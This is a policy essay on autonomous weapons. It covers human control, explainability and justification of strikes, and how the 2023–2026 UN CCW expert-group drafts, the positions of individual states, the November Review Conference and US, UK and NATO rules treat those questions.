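Some defenders of autonomous weapons see no need for a person in each decision if the weapon reliably does what the law and its users require. Enemark told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that defenders generally expect autonomy to produce ethically better outcomes than human control, while opponents insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons enough. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem a further requirement of human control would solve if an autonomous weapon could be used in full compliance with the law of war.

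The case against requiring human approval is strongest where approval would lead to more deaths. Suppose that in some setting an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than weapons whose targets a person approves. Requiring approval would then let an officer give a reason for each death, but more civilians would die. Their families would get a better explanation, but some of them would not have lost anyone if the autonomous weapon had been used. The officer's reasons might also be false, as Ramos's were, or copied from a screen. At least 30 countries already use defensive systems that can fire at incoming missiles or aircraft without a person approving each shot, and few people think that sailors should die because a system had to wait for approval.

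Ramos accepts part of this, saying that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. But Ramos opposes using them in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

Even on the effects view, someone has to decide whether past results apply to tonight's road, and explain that decision if it goes wrong. Judging a weapon by its effects therefore still requires control over the launch, but not over individual attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this in principle, since they don't require the controlling person to be near the attack in time or space, but they doubt that careful planning is enough in practice. Among other things, a general would have to judge how accurate the weapon is, whether it can follow the law in that place, whether anyone could switch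 it off, and whether the enemy could take it over.

Article 36 gave a reason for human control that doesn't depend on its effects. In its view, the law of war has moral force because people who could break its rules repeatedly choose to follow them. A machine that always complies hasn't made that choice, so handing it these judgements would change the nature of the law even if the results improved. Someone who judges control by its effects can answer that the commander still makes such a choice when launching the weapon. That answer is convincing if the weapon operates for five minutes over an empty field, but much less so if it operates for a day over a city.

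### Control without an explanation, and the reverse

People can explain the causes of an attack that nobody controlled. If a weapon failed to respond to an abort command and hit a truck, engineers might find the faulty line of code and explain the whole flight.

Justifying an attack does require meaningful human control, because only someone who could have prevented the attack can say why they allowed it. The kind of control they had determines whether they can justify the attack on a particular truck or only the decision to launch the weapon. Anyone who believes, like the farmer's wife, that each victim is owed a justification for the particular attack has to demand human control over individual attacks and accept any resulting loss of speed or lives.

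But control doesn't guarantee even a justification. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. On their account, the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. The commander could explain the attack but couldn't justify it.

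A commander with good reasons may also never have to give them to anyone outside the army. None of the three accounts of control gives a victim's family a right to hear from the person in control. A government could have a person decide on every attack and still classify all the reasons, so recording them and telling the family would have to be a separate duty.

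## What have states agreed to require?

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. Their drafts deal mostly with what an army's own personnel should be able to understand, and in 2026 governments disagreed over whether a weapon has to be "explainable" even to those personnel.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the group of governmental experts worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as positions shifted. The group had to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

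### How "explainable" came and went

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), published four successive drafts between December 2025 and September 2026. The treatment of explanation changed several times:

| Text | What it contained on explanation |
|---|---|
| The group's report, May 2023 | Nothing on explainability |
| An earlier rolling text | Effects "explainable to those responsible for their use" |
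| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | No "explainable", but people should understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and expected effects |
| Draft report, 7 July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | The disputed terms, with clarifications |
| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | None of the four terms, but a requirement that use and expected effects "can be understood" |

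Many governments had already asked for these terms in 2023 and failed to get them, according to *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023), a complaint by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recommended realistic testing, operator training and "understandable human-machine interfaces". But a supervisor could easily understand a display that shows a red box around a truck and a three-second countdown without learning why the weapon picked that truck.

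Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in an online consultation on 28 January noticed that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been removed. Human Rights Watch asked the group to restore the whole line in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), arguing that human control can't be meaningful without these qualities. Stop Killer Robots made the same request in March in *Box IV* (2026), and by July the chair had put the terms back.

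The ICRC welcomed the July draft and urged governments to keep it as a baseline. It linked the four terms to another paragraph, which prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. The ICRC considers that the two paragraphs together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If so, explainability would be part of how an army shows that it can direct a weapon at a lawful target.

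The ICRC also proposed two additions for any future treaty, both about what the weapons may attack. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces would acquire them.

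The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a bus that carries troops may become a protected civilian object again before the weapon strikes. The limit would remove this source of error, but a weapon designed to attack only rocket launchers could still misidentify a farm truck as one.

### Who wanted what in September

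The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. An automatic transcript of part of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records several views on the paragraph with the disputed terms.

Mexico welcomed the inclusion of predictability, explainability and traceability, which it thought made the text more legally consistent and laid a foundation for human control and accountability. Peru wanted the final draft to mention the traceability and explainability of the weapons' effects. Ukraine supported keeping predictability and reliability in the text. Its delegate called the paragraph "ordinary common sense", since anyone responsible for using a weapon has an interest in both.

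Australia could accept "predictable" and "explainable" if the text qualified them with a word such as "adequately". Its delegate said it was important that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its use lawful. Singapore also wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" restored, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the paragraph set.

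No weapon is completely predictable, so a requirement that weapons be predictable, read strictly, would also rule out artillery. The qualifier "adequately" avoids this, but it leaves each army to decide whether a weapon that attacks 2% of farm trucks is predictable enough.

Britain wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Its delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning. Britain was most worried about "traceable", because a reader might think it meant tracing an attack back to an accountable person. The delegate said that in technical use it means being able to reconstruct a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Britain thought this was so close to explainability that the text should just say "explainability".

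That change would make the sentence tidier, but it could weaken the case for keeping records. An engineer doesn't need the sensor data from a strike to explain how a weapon's software generally recognises launchers, but an investigator would need it to explain that strike.

When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he told the group that some delegations, which he didn't name, didn't think the terms were agreed parts of the law of war or had a shared meaning. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the terms because many other delegations cared about them, and he added explanations of what each one required.

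### What survived

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the terms had been removed by the time the group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September. It names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, though that criticism covers the whole report, not only this deletion.

Switzerland had warned the day before that further deletions could endanger the whole package, and Belgium and Brazil had also opposed diluting it further. All three still joined the consensus. The following week Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

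At that meeting, the chair summarised the remaining text as a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The December draft had asked states to ensure that people understood them. The chair changed this in September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone has understood something.

The difference could matter after a strike. An army might meet the new standard with a clear test report, even if its commander never opened it. The older law would still count against that commander under the test applied to General Galić.

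The new requirement also concerns what people can know before a launch, not why a weapon picked one truck over another. This is close to Wood's view that soldiers need predictable weapons more than explanations. Kwik and Van Engers could accept the requirement only if it also obliged someone to find out when the software fails.

Governments also argued over verbs. In these drafts, "should" introduces a recommendation, while "must" generally introduces what states already consider a duty. "Shall" is the usual verb in treaties. A paragraph in the December draft said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. Some delegations rejected "shall" because the text wasn't a treaty, but "should" risked weakening existing duties, so the chair deleted the paragraph.

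Hours before the adoption, Türkiye read out a list of paragraphs that used "must", according to the United Nations transcript. The list included the paragraph on legal reviews of new weapons, which had been under "should" in December. Judging by the order of the earlier drafts, it also included two paragraphs on human responsibility. It didn't include the paragraph after the one on legal reviews, where the earlier drafts had dealt with understanding the weapon. This suggests that understanding the weapon remained a recommendation, though Türkiye said the list was incomplete.

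Even the word "must" may add little to what states already have to do. Türkiye, which hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, accepted these paragraphs only as a description of each state's existing duties. It denied that they were settled customary law or created any new obligation.

### Explainable to whom?

Every proposal for explainability in the debate concerned people on the attacking side. The deleted line referred to "those responsible for their use", Australia wanted explainability to inform human judgement, and Britain mentioned those who decide on development and use. Neither of the ICRC's additions would have required an army to explain an attack to anyone outside it.

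The December draft's provision on investigations came closest to helping affected people. It required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of the law of war, and for acting on them. It didn't require states to tell survivors or families the result.

Peru suggested dropping the word "internal". Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations was already customary law and didn't belong exclusively to a state's internal affairs. This matters to Ukraine because, in a case like the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the families would learn nothing from an investigation inside the Russian armed forces unless Russia published it. The chair's revised draft instead kept what he called the essence of the paragraph, without interfering in internal matters.

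Türkiye also stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Families rarely need either, and an army could answer their most basic questions without revealing code.

### The Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, including 66 parties to the convention. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, the count was 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes that figure as including states that were only open to negotiating.

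The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the drafting is finished.

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It also said that these weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm that the law of war exists to limit. Russia agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Jurist reports that in November Russia also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had called for balancing humanitarian concerns with national defence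 interests.

The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September its delegate called the remaining work on the draft largely technical and said the text had to state legal principles correctly and make clear where it went beyond the law. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records that the United States had shown the same concern in opposing "judgement and control" as a single standard. It objected that states would interpret the standard differently, and wanted the text to spell out existing legal requirements in detail. Austria replied that control wasn't far from existing law, since the rules on precaution already connect control with predictability.

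The American objection to "explainable" has some merit. If nobody agrees on what the word requires, two armies could both claim to comply while doing very different things. But the law of war contains other vague words, such as "feasible" and "excessive", and armies and courts have made their meaning somewhat clearer by applying them to cases. Governments could have defined "explainable" in the text, as the chair had begun to do.

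Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that most participating governments thought the existing laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting. Austria had argued in September that only negotiations with a clear goal, not another mandate for discussion, would resolve the remaining issues. It also warned that without common rules, each state would develop its own interpretation of the law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how the dispute over binding language had already divided the group in March.

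The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", given that the need for consensus had ruled out a treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that would delay bans on weapons that target people. Both sides have a point, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument, not only to discuss one, but a state that dislikes the result can still insist in 2028 that it be voluntary.

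### National and alliance rules

Some governments that couldn't agree on explainability at the UN have accepted something like it in their own rules. The main American text is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. Britain's defence ministry set out principles for military AI in June 2022. NATO adopted its own principles in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

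| Rule | Wording | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Technologies and data sources "explainable by relevant personnel" | Defense Department personnel, including trained operators |
| UK principles | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Individuals whose role requires it |
| NATO principles | Applications "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Not specified |

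The deleted UN line called for effects that were explainable *to* the people responsible, whereas the American directive calls for technology that is explainable *by* relevant personnel. This small difference is useful because someone who can explain the technology to a reviewer could, in principle, also explain it to an inquiry or a family, though the directive doesn't require this. The requirement applies to the design of the weapon's hardware and software, and what is appropriate depends on the possible consequences of a mistaken attack.

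The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve certain kinds of weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

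Britain's policy is the most explicit about what the public should be told. Britain considers complete transparency about how each system works neither desirable nor practical, but it promises to be as open as national security allows about what its systems do and how it intends to use them. This openness wouldn't necessarily help a family in another country ask about a particular strike.

NATO's principle is titled "Explainability and Traceability", the two terms that Britain wanted to merge in Geneva. It relies on review procedures and on testing by the alliance or its members, and lets them decide how much understanding is appropriate.

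These rules show that the United States and its allies don't regard explainability as impossible or useless for military AI. They disagree about whether it should be an obligation to other states. A defence ministry can rewrite its own directive or principles, and no foreign government can claim a breach.

### If the text became binding

A protocol would bind only the states that accept it, because the convention lets its parties choose which protocols to join. If Russia did not join, the people who programmed the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia would have no new duties under it.

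The paragraphs that repeat existing law would have the least effect on states that joined a binding protocol, though the effect would be larger for those outside Additional Protocol I. The United States, for example, already reviews new weapons under its own policy, but if it joined, it could no longer drop the reviews just by changing that policy.

A binding requirement that a weapon "can be understood" would have most effect before the weapon reached any battlefield. An army would have to demand that the manufacturer provide test results, manuals and training explaining what the weapon was likely to do where the army planned to use it. At an event that UNODA lists, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute described procurement as the stage when states put such conditions into practice. Even before a weapon had killed anyone, its buyer could then be in breach of the protocol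 if it was sold without any test results for farm trucks.

The word "traceable" could have required armies to keep records of strikes, which the adopted wording appears not to do. Suppose an inquiry asks for the log of a strike, and the army replies that the software kept none. If weapons had to be traceable, the missing log could itself be a violation, and the inquiry could report it even if nobody ever learned why the weapon chose its target. Under a duty to make effects understandable, the army could answer that its commander had understood the weapon well enough before launch.

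Neither duty would give a family the right to see the log. To create that right, negotiators could borrow from the convention's Protocol V, adopted in 2003, which deals with unexploded shells and bombs. It requires parties to record, as far as practicable, what explosive ordnance they used and where. After the fighting stops, they must give that information to whoever controls the area, subject to their own legitimate security interests. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have joined the protocol.

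An equivalent rule for autonomous weapons could require a record of the time and area of each launch and the general type of target. Protocol V is meant to help people clear explosives, and its records don't show why anyone died. But from a record of launches, the farmer's family could at least learn that a weapon searching for rocket launchers was active over his road that morning, and which army had sent it.
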